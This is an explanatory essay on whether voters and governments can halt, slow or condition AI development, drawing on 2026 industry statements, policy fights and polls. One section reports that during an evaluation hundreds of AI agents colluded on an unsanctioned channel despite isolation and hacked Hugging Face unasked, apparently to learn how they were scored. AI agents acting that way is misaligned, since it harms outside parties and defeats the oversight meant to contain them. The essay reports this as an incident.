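# Can Democratic Politics Stop AI Development That Elites and Companies Favour?

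## What does it mean to say that AI cannot be stopped?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now mostly means large models that companies train on huge amounts of data in buildings full of specialised chips. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their products have raised fears about jobs, the concentration of wealth and, even among the people who run the labs, human extinction. If most voters in a democracy wanted AI development to stop or slow down, could they get their way?

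Many people think democratic politics could not stop AI development. One of the fullest statements of that view comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* calls stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple and needs little more than data and raw computation, so if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he expects authoritarian countries would keep going. He sees no way to persuade them to stop, because powerful AI is so valuable and there is no means of enforcing a deal. He adds that trillions of dollars a year are at stake, which makes it hard to get even the simplest rules passed at home.

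Others reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. In *The New Aristocracy*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, Simon Maughan wrote that "states cannot stop globally competitive technologies" and that this is a lesson of history. From the left, ZNetwork's *AI populism could redeem the AI transition* assumes that AI will happen because nobody is credibly resisting the capital behind it. Governments compete to host the industry, and pension funds have money in it. The essay advises giving up on stopping AI and fighting over who owns the proceeds.

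President Donald Trump is a more doubtful case. In a July 2025 speech to industry leaders, he compared the AI industry to a baby that has to thrive, then said, "We can't stop it with politics" (Michigan Public, 2025). He probably meant that politics must not stop AI, since his next sentence was about foolish rules. People in this debate often say "cannot" when they mean "must not", which presents a preference as a forecast.

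The journalist Garrison Lovely denies that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, is inevitable. In The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), he writes that "no technology is inevitable". He argues that governments care about employment and social stability as well as growth, and that training an advanced model takes enormous supercomputers, which states can find and regulate, with chips from a very concentrated industry. He concedes that AGI can't be ruled out over many millennia, but thinks it matters a great deal whether it arrives in five years or a hundred.

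Lovely and Amodei disagree less than their slogans suggest. Amodei also wants to use the chip supply, in his case to hold authoritarian countries back for a few years so that democracies can build more carefully. If that would work, governments have some means of slowing AI development, even abroad. The two men disagree about whether anyone could use it to slow all the competitors at once. Amodei has since shifted his position, calling in September 2026 for a joint slowdown and for negotiations with China. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that several heads of rival companies backed him, while Trump refused.

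### The argument in three premises

Together, these statements form an argument whose parts need different evidence. "Elites" here means people whose office, wealth or expertise gives them direct influence on policy, such as senior officials, executives, large investors and leading researchers.

1. Elites agree on building AI.
2. When elites agree, policy follows them and not the public.
3. Competition, between companies and between countries, would defeat even a government that wanted to stop.

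Therefore democratic politics cannot stop AI.

The premises about elite agreement and elite influence together imply that no government will try to stop AI. The premise about competition implies that a government that did try would fail. Each argument supports the conclusion on its own, so a critic has to rebut both. Finding a country whose voters overruled its executives is not enough if a rival country would have carried on, and a workable treaty does not help if nobody in office wants to sign it. Among the writers above, ZNetwork's essay makes the first argument, focusing on money and the absence of opposition, Maughan relies almost wholly on competition, and Amodei uses both arguments.

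What elites say is weak evidence for the premise that they agree about AI, or against it. A chief executive can call for a slowdown while approving a larger training run. Better evidence against the premise would be dissent that requires a sacrifice, such as a company holding back a profitable model while its rivals sell theirs, investors pulling out, or legislators voting against their own party's leadership. The premise should also specify what elites agree about, because people who all want AI may still fight bitterly over how fast to build it and who pays when it does harm.

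The premise that policy follows elites can be tested only on issues where elites wanted one thing and most of the public wanted another. If both wanted the same law, its passage does not show whose wishes counted. A single public victory would disprove the claim that elites always win, but the argument could still hold if they nearly always win. The evidence therefore has to be a record of wins and losses, preferably on issues where companies had a lot of money at stake. A law that passed over the industry's organised opposition would be stronger evidence of public influence than one the industry had helped to write.

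The premise about competition covers two kinds of rivalry, between companies and between countries. A national law binds every company in the country at once, so each can slow down without losing ground to the others. Rivalry between companies is therefore, if anything, a reason to legislate. Rivalry between countries is the harder problem, because no legislature can bind a foreign laboratory. Governments as well as companies then face race dynamics, the pressure to hurry because they expect their competitors to. Evidence against the premise would include past cases in which rival states all left a valuable technology alone, a reliable way to check that a rival had stopped, or signs that the rival was too far behind to profit from a pause. Maughan objects that a government can slow only the AI created under its own jurisdiction. That is true, but US jurisdiction includes OpenAI, Anthropic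 and Google, which gives the United States more control over AI development than most governments have.

### Four degrees of restraint

"Stop" covers too much. At least four policies go under that name or near it:

- A halt is an enforced end to the development of more capable AI systems.
- A slowdown lets development continue at a deliberately reduced pace. Some company leaders call this pacing.
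- Conditions are legal duties, such as testing, audits, incident reports or liability for damage, that leave development legal.
- Local refusal means that a town, county or state blocks AI facilities or uses within its own borders.

Foreign competition affects these measures very unevenly. A halt fails if one capable country stays out of it, unless the others can cut off its chips. A country with a lead can slow down somewhat without falling behind, up to the size of its lead. Conditions on development help a rival only to the extent that they cause delay and expense, which for an incident report is almost nothing. A county can refuse a data centre without any foreign government's consent, but the company can go to the next county, so many counties have to refuse before they affect the total built.

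An episode in June 2026 shows why the distinction between halting AI and setting conditions on it matters. The White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar, it had to use export control law because the country had no AI safety statute. The claim that AI cannot be stopped held up well as a claim about halting development, since Anthropic kept developing models throughout and the ban soon ended. But the claim was false if it meant that governments cannot set conditions. The administration was committed to winning the AI race and refused any slowdown that September, yet it quickly made a leading company's market access depend on a security requirement, using an old law written for other purposes.

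Officials imposed the ban on security grounds, and voters did not ask for it. It therefore shows that the state can restrain a frontier lab, but leaves open whether the public can make the state do so. The episode also lends some support to the view that AI cannot be stopped, because a restriction in one country gave others a new reason to build. Maughan describes how people abroad reasoned that they would need their own models if they could not rely on American ones, and "sovereign AI" went to the top of the political agenda.

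### Older versions of the idea

The idea that technology follows its own course, which historians call technological determinism, is much older than AI. Thomas Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, defined it as the widely held belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. He recalled engineering professors who dismissed politics as irrational and irrelevant. Hughes and most later historians of technology rejected determinism because it did not fit the historical record. Hughes gives the example of steamboats, which builders adapted to the local geography, so boats on the Mississippi differed in their technical details from boats on the eastern rivers. Such differences make it hard to argue that a machine has one best form towards which it must develop.

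The view that replaced determinism still saw limits on how freely societies can choose their technology. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) took seriously the feeling that technology had got out of control, and looked for its causes in how people come to depend on large systems, which in turn depend on other systems. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, Winner called the result "technological drift", in which societies commit themselves gradually without noticing how hard it will be to back out. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which, as Mars Hill Audio explains it, people adjust their ends to match the means they have. A government that stakes its growth plans on AI, and then treats any limit on AI as a limit on growth, is a plausible example. In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, Gina Neff (2025) describes something similar in Britain,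 where the Labour government tied the country's economic future to AI, and critics brand anyone who calls for regulation of the tech sector as anti-growth.

Hughes's own term was technological momentum, which he developed in his 1983 history of electric power. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) recounts that he treated power networks as systems whose outcomes depend on both social pressures and technical possibilities. A young system is fairly easy to shape. As it grows, it acquires factories, along with trained staff, investors, suppliers and customers who have reasons to keep it moving in the same direction. By then it shapes society more than society shapes it. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, says that strong forces steer development, yet technology "is not fate but depends on our choices".

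In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem for governments that is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A society can change a technology cheaply in its early stages, but cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industry and habit have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Momentum and the Collingridge dilemma support a weaker but more defensible claim about AI. They imply that restraint gets harder with each year of investment, not that it is impossible. They also imply that restraint was once easy. Amodei disagrees, writing that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or arguably from the control of fire.

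### How the belief can make itself true

The belief that AI is unstoppable affects how people act, whether or not it is true. A company that expects its rivals to build a system regardless has a reason to build it first. Legislators who think a limit is futile will work on something else, and investors who expect the industry to win will fund it, which helps it succeed. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how industry narratives make the present course of AI appear inevitable, and Lovely in The Guardian asks why anyone who really thought AGI was inevitable would bother to argue for it.

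The standard historical case is the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was close and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) traces the Manhattan Project back to that warning. The Americans raced to build a bomb before Germany did, but the Germans never made a sustained effort to build one. The case has limits as evidence, because nobody in Washington could have known in 1939 what Germany would do, and the bomb did get built. But it does show that a country can start racing against a rival that isn't racing.

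In the same essay, Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity both false and self-fulfilling. He does not consider whether his own view that the technology itself was inevitable could also be self-fulfilling, though the mechanism is the same.

The belief that AI cannot be stopped can also backfire. Artificial Futures' *Artificial Debates*, a newsletter essay on populism, predicts that some political force will campaign to ban AI outright, partly because the industry has talked so much about inevitability that nobody has made the case for AI to ordinary voters. "Because it will happen anyway" is a poor answer to a populist who asks in a debate why the country is building something its own makers call dangerous.

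### The American institutions involved

Most frontier labs are American, so much of the evidence depends on a few features of US politics that readers elsewhere may not know.

A federal law has to pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate in the same form. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a united minority of 41 can block them, though certain budget bills are exempt. The president can veto what Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Each of these steps is a veto point, a place where one refusal is enough to stop a decision. Since AI development is legal unless a law restricts it, veto points in Congress mostly protect the developers.

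They can also protect restraint by making it harder for Congress to preempt state AI laws. A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Companies that dislike state AI laws therefore have a reason to want a single, lighter federal rule. But a bill to preempt the states normally needs 60 Senate votes, and without them the state laws remain in force. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. He can tell federal agencies what to do under existing statutes, as in the June ban, but his successor can reverse the instruction. When Trump took office in January 2025, he revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight.

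Money enters elections mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Court rulings in 2010 made them possible. A super PAC can buy advertisements against a legislator who supports AI regulation, and the advertisements need not mention AI.

Local ballot measures bypass the legislature. In many places, residents who collect enough signatures can put a question to a direct vote, such as whether to change the zoning rules that a data centre depends on. The rules differ from state to state, and a state government can often overrule its towns. But local inaction can be enough to block a data centre, because a large building usually needs a permit, whereas inaction in Congress leaves companies free to train models without asking anyone.

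## Do governments, companies and investors agree about building AI?

The best evidence that elites agree on building AI is how much they spend on it. Early in 2026 Amazon told shareholders to expect capital spending of about $200 billion that year. Alphabet, which owns Google, forecast $175 to $185 billion, and Meta $115 to $135 billion. Together the three companies expected to spend about $500 billion, up from roughly $295 billion in 2025. Some of Amazon's money goes on warehouses and delivery, but most of the total pays for data centres and the chips inside them. Chips lose their value within a few years, so a company that overbuilds can't get its money back by selling the equipment.

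Outside investors have been just as willing to fund AI. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

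### What governments have in common

Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed much more about AI safety rules than about building data centres. Both wanted the data centres built in the United States and China kept behind in AI, though they differed over what to ask of the companies in return. Biden restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, and in his last week in office he ordered federal agencies to lease public land for AI data centres. Trump replaced that order with his own in July 2025, which dropped the clean-energy conditions but kept the plan to open federal land. He also kept the chip controls, but loosened them enough for Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to sell some of its better products in China.

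States have competed for data centres with tax breaks. More than 30 exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment, which can save a developer tens of millions of dollars on one site. Governors of both parties have defended the policy. When Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend its exemption, Brian Kemp, a Republican, vetoed the bill. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025. But governors can withdraw their support. JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat who signed his state's tax break into law in 2019, proposed in February 2026 to suspend it for two years.

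Other governments have programmes of their own:

- The European Commission announced a plan in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing sites.
- Britain promised in January 2025 to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and to create "AI growth zones" with easier planning rules.
- The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States in May 2025 on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in the same month.
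- China's State Council set a target in August 2025 of putting AI agents and devices into more than 70% of the relevant uses by 2027.

These programmes are good evidence that governments want AI, but not that they want it without rules. The EU's AI Act, which puts legal duties on developers, came into force six months before the EU launched its investment plan. China requires companies to register public chatbots with the authorities before launch. Governments can subsidise an industry while regulating it, as most do with farming and aviation.

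### Believing in AI and profiting from it

Elites may agree about building AI because they think it will be good for the world, or because they expect to gain from it. The second reason is more widely shared. A regulated electric utility earns a return on the power stations and lines it builds, so it welcomes a data centre that needs a new power station, whatever the computers inside do. Nvidia sells the chips, and building unions have backed data centres because their members get the construction work. A pension fund that tracks the American stock market has a lot of money in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, even if its trustees have never discussed AI.

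None of these groups needs AI to become more capable. Utilities want to sell electricity and unions want construction contracts, and data centres that run existing models provide both. A law that made frontier labs test their models for longer before release would probably cost these groups little. A halt would cost them more, because companies now build data centres in the expectation that better models will attract customers. The coalition with an interest in AI is therefore a strong obstacle to a halt, but a weaker one to a slowdown or to conditions on development.

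AI labs can have a strong financial interest in building technology they believe is dangerous. Basu, citing Reuters, wrote that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People bought the shares anyway. Their purchases don't show whether they thought the warning was exaggerated, or thought someone would build the technology regardless and wanted a share of the profits.

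### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could find and exploit security flaws. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. It found that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, which is a more mundane aim than plotting against humanity. It is still worrying that hundreds of agents cooperated on this and committed a serious intrusion in the process, and that the safeguards meant to keep them apart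 failed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive concedes that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also refuses to treat the break-in as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

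*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI reacted first, pausing frontier training efforts in August and moving resources to safety work. Staff at the labs had already pressed for something broader in July, when 1,134 of them signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making models behave as people intend, well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

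### 12 September 2026

The heads of the labs then publicly took up the cause within nine hours on one Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the order of events in Washington time.

Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m., and by 7 p.m. leaders of three other AI companies had expressed support. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, quoted it with the comment "Dario is right". Musk had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed working through but the direction was right.

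Amodei said he changed his mind about speed because of the break-in and because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He said recursive self-improvement had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He had not supported earlier calls for a pause, which go back to 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Researchers would have had little to study with the extra time then, but they have plenty to study in 2026.

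His essay sets out a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

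Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators at once, and OpenAI did the same. That step requires a lab to give up some secrecy but slows it very little. The second step, the most important part of the plan, would slow development. Labs cannot safely take it without the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. Stanciuc reported that Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver.

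Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman similarly said that AI progress would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). A slowdown defined Altman's way is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have gone without pacing. A lab could speed up every year and still say, perhaps truthfully, that it was holding back.

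### Who refused

Trump refused the next day. At his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but blamed the concern on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Stanciuc. He was objecting both that the United States must stay ahead of China and that the dangers are imaginary. The second objection matters more for the prospects of a deal, because even a president who distrusted China might seek a treaty he could verify if he feared an AI catastrophe.

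Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected coordination. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and can do so on its own. He thinks companies don't need a joint plan because they already face significant liability for harm. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further and said that "we don't need any new laws". He thinks each company should pace itself until it is confident that customers will like the product.

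Both men had a commercial reason to say so. Nvidia earns more when its customers race to buy chips, and Meta does not have one of the leading models, so a shared limit on the pace of development might keep it behind its rivals. But Musk endorsed the call even though his company, xAI, also trails the leaders. An executive's commercial interests are a fair but imperfect guide to their position on AI.

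The charge of self-interest also came from the other side. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else a ploy for the election season. Regulatory capture means that an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion was reasonable, because a leading lab can afford permanent evaluators and long safety tests more easily than a newcomer can. Berkowitz suggested another motive, that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. By then, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI.

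Sacks's dare was only partly fair. Any lab can delay its own training run, but labs needed legal protection to agree on a joint limit, and the administration he supported was declining to give it.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators, but objected to frontier labs running the effort alone. He wrote that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needed broad representation from other companies, countries and universities. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with the aim of building advanced AI safely, but complained that Anthropic treats its model Claude too much like a person, which he thinks adds to the danger.

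The people who endorsed pacing also disagreed about who should do the checking. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model should be released. He would rather have competitors test each other's models for a week or two, since rivals have a strong incentive to find faults. Hassabis had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. OpenAI, as Huamani described its policy, wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Amodei wanted most of these things and a government role as well. The four men agreed on a general direction but on few details that a legislator could write into law.

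### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump got the quarrelling executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that he called "morally binding" and likened to a constitution. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that he also supported building more data centres at the same event.

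Zuckerberg and Huang could sign because the accord sets no speed limit and no penalties. Amodei could sign because it endorses outside evaluators, and he told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks treated it as settling the matter, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. The accord also vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves a later government room to do more. Basu summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, stay optimistic and "police yourselves".

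The accord shows that the September plan's proposal for outside evaluators had support from the whole industry and the president, at least in principle, but its proposal for a deliberate slowdown did not. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October. His position was somewhat flexible, though, because the White House had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

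### Has any lab slowed down?

Two labs have delayed some of their work. One of them, OpenAI, paused frontier training efforts in August, before the joint call, but kept selling its products. Six weeks later, at its annual developer conference, it unveiled a new personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

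Attempts at a joint slowdown have gone less well. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Altman said in mid-September that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google, and that he wanted a compact between Washington and Beijing. In October he described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would discover how hard it is to pace the technology at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

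Anthropic's delay is the better documented. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety projects. Its current models stayed on sale. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and he promised to extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

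Delaying Anthropic's training run by six weeks will slow AI down very little, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and favours a much stronger slowdown. In the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the run starts later but with a better training recipe.

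Anthropic has made a less conspicuous promise that may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a more capable new model to help build the next one. This would directly slow recursive self-improvement, because each generation of models would start to speed up research two weeks later than it could have. Lifland projects that if a leading lab kept to this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but the ranking is plausible.

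| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, adopted throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Meanwhile Anthropic has been speeding up. Weeks before the announcement, METR had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, at Anthropic's invitation. It estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, ABC News reported. This is consistent with the delay, because a company can hold back a little and still move faster than it did the year before.

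The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, thinks Anthropic is still racing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading the field draws other labs into the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Amodei denies that he is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

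The labs have made small sacrifices for the sake of caution. OpenAI gave up a stock market listing for the year but kept seeking private money. Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks and gave up the full-time work of 100 specialists. Investors gave up nothing, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The rise may have had other causes, since the company had been listed for only eleven days, but investors clearly did not rush to sell shares in a lab that promised to be slower and safer.

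### From Sanders to Bannon

The people who want to stop AI development are mostly outside the industry, and they come from opposite ends of politics. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a call for a pause in 2023, held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September, three days after the executives' statements. Participants included Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts a populist talk show.

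Sanders treats AI as part of his long quarrel with the very rich. He addressed the AI companies' chief executives directly and told them to stop pouring money into super PACs. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had the simplest proposal: "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control." *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reported that the audience applauded vigorously. Sanders and Casar were about to publish a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence.

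Bannon makes a similar demand from the nationalist right, where many of Trump's supporters distrust Silicon Valley and see AI as a threat to workers and families. He helped to elect Trump, but on this subject his views are closer to Sanders's. In October 2025 he signed a statement, organised by the same institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it.

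An alliance like this can attract a crowd more easily than it can write a law. Its members dislike the same companies and agree about the most dangerous systems, but they disagree about taxes, unions and the size of the state, which all matter once someone has to design an agency and pay for it. Janssen found a real appetite for a fight, but thought it unclear how that would translate into action, and noted that the House members who opened the conference were divided on how to regulate AI.

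Lifland and his colleagues make a stronger version of the same demand, using a different argument. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei disagrees with them. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

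### How deep the quarrel goes

Nearly all the disagreement among the people who run AI companies, finance them or govern the United States is about the pace and oversight of AI development. Amodei and Huang disagree sharply about whether the country needs new laws, but both expect their companies to keep building or equipping more capable systems. Even the critics rarely want to get rid of AI altogether. The ban that Casar and Sanders proposed, for example, would apply to superintelligence but not to today's chatbots.

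Company leaders and the government still disagree seriously about oversight. In his November essay, Amodei asked for laws that would let the government block a dangerous model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its release. He also wanted states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable in court even if they had obeyed the law. Huang wants none of this, and Trump has offered a one-page voluntary document. If Congress took up such a law, some powerful companies would support it and others would oppose it.

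Elites agree on building AI, which supports the conclusion that they won't halt it voluntarily. But they don't agree that it should be built as fast as possible or without legal duties. An argument that AI development can't be slowed or made subject to conditions therefore can't rely on elite consensus.

| Position | Who holds it | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Build fast | Trump, Sacks, Zuckerberg, Huang | Companies that police themselves, with no coordinated slowdown |
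| Build at a slower pace | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk; Nadella, if more than a few labs set the terms | Outside checks on the labs and time for safety work to catch up |
| Halt | Sanders, Casar and Bannon, for superintelligence; Lifland, for AI research and development while the US seeks a deal with China | A ban or a pause, enforced by law |

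## What do voters want done about AI?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026, less than two weeks after the heads of the labs called for a slowdown and Trump refused one. 64% said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% found it too slow. The "too fast" share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

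In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said so about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 31% approved, though some of those who disapproved probably disapprove of him on most subjects.

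These numbers are more trustworthy than most because NORC draws its respondents from a randomly recruited panel, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, and neither organisation campaigns on AI. Many other polls on the subject come from groups with a position to defend.

### Halt, slowdown or conditions

Someone can say that AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular law. Polls about specific measures are more useful for learning what voters want done, though their sponsors are often less neutral.

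The bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September would come close to halting AI development. It would ban superintelligence and stop the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal, and more than two thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Because the proposal combines a pause with a ban, the result doesn't show how many people want each.

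Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question in the same month. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. As Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Voters who oppose companies building it do not necessarily want a law against it.

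Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports an earlier survey, from the summer of 2025, that asked 1,509 adults about a pause by itself. It found that 67% supported a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% opposed it. The question began by saying that some experts had proposed the idea, which makes it easier to agree. But more than a third of respondents were strongly in favour, so the wording does not explain all of the support.

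Conditions on AI development are more popular still. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters wanted strong regulation and preferred oversight like that of medicines to self-regulation by the industry. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe before selling it, so people who want the same for AI are asking for a condition strict enough to slow development. The 8 in 10 who want human control of AI are harder to classify, because they endorsed a goal. Some might think that safety tests would achieve it, and others that only a ban would.

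About as many Americans oppose AI data centres in their area as support a pause. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) reported in August that Gallup had put local opposition at 71%. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank that wants more AI, wrote that this opposition had risen by more than 30 points in less than a year and was now higher than opposition to a nearby nuclear plant.

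| Degree of restraint | Subject of the question | Answer | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Pausing advanced AI until rules exist and banning superintelligence | More than two thirds agree | Data for Progress, September 2026 |
| Halt | Companies building superintelligence | 58% oppose | Bryson Gillette, September 2026 |
| Slowdown | Pace of AI development | 64% say too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
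| Conditions | Strong regulation, as for medicines | About 75% in favour | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 |
| Local refusal | An AI data centre nearby | 71% oppose | Gallup, 2026 |

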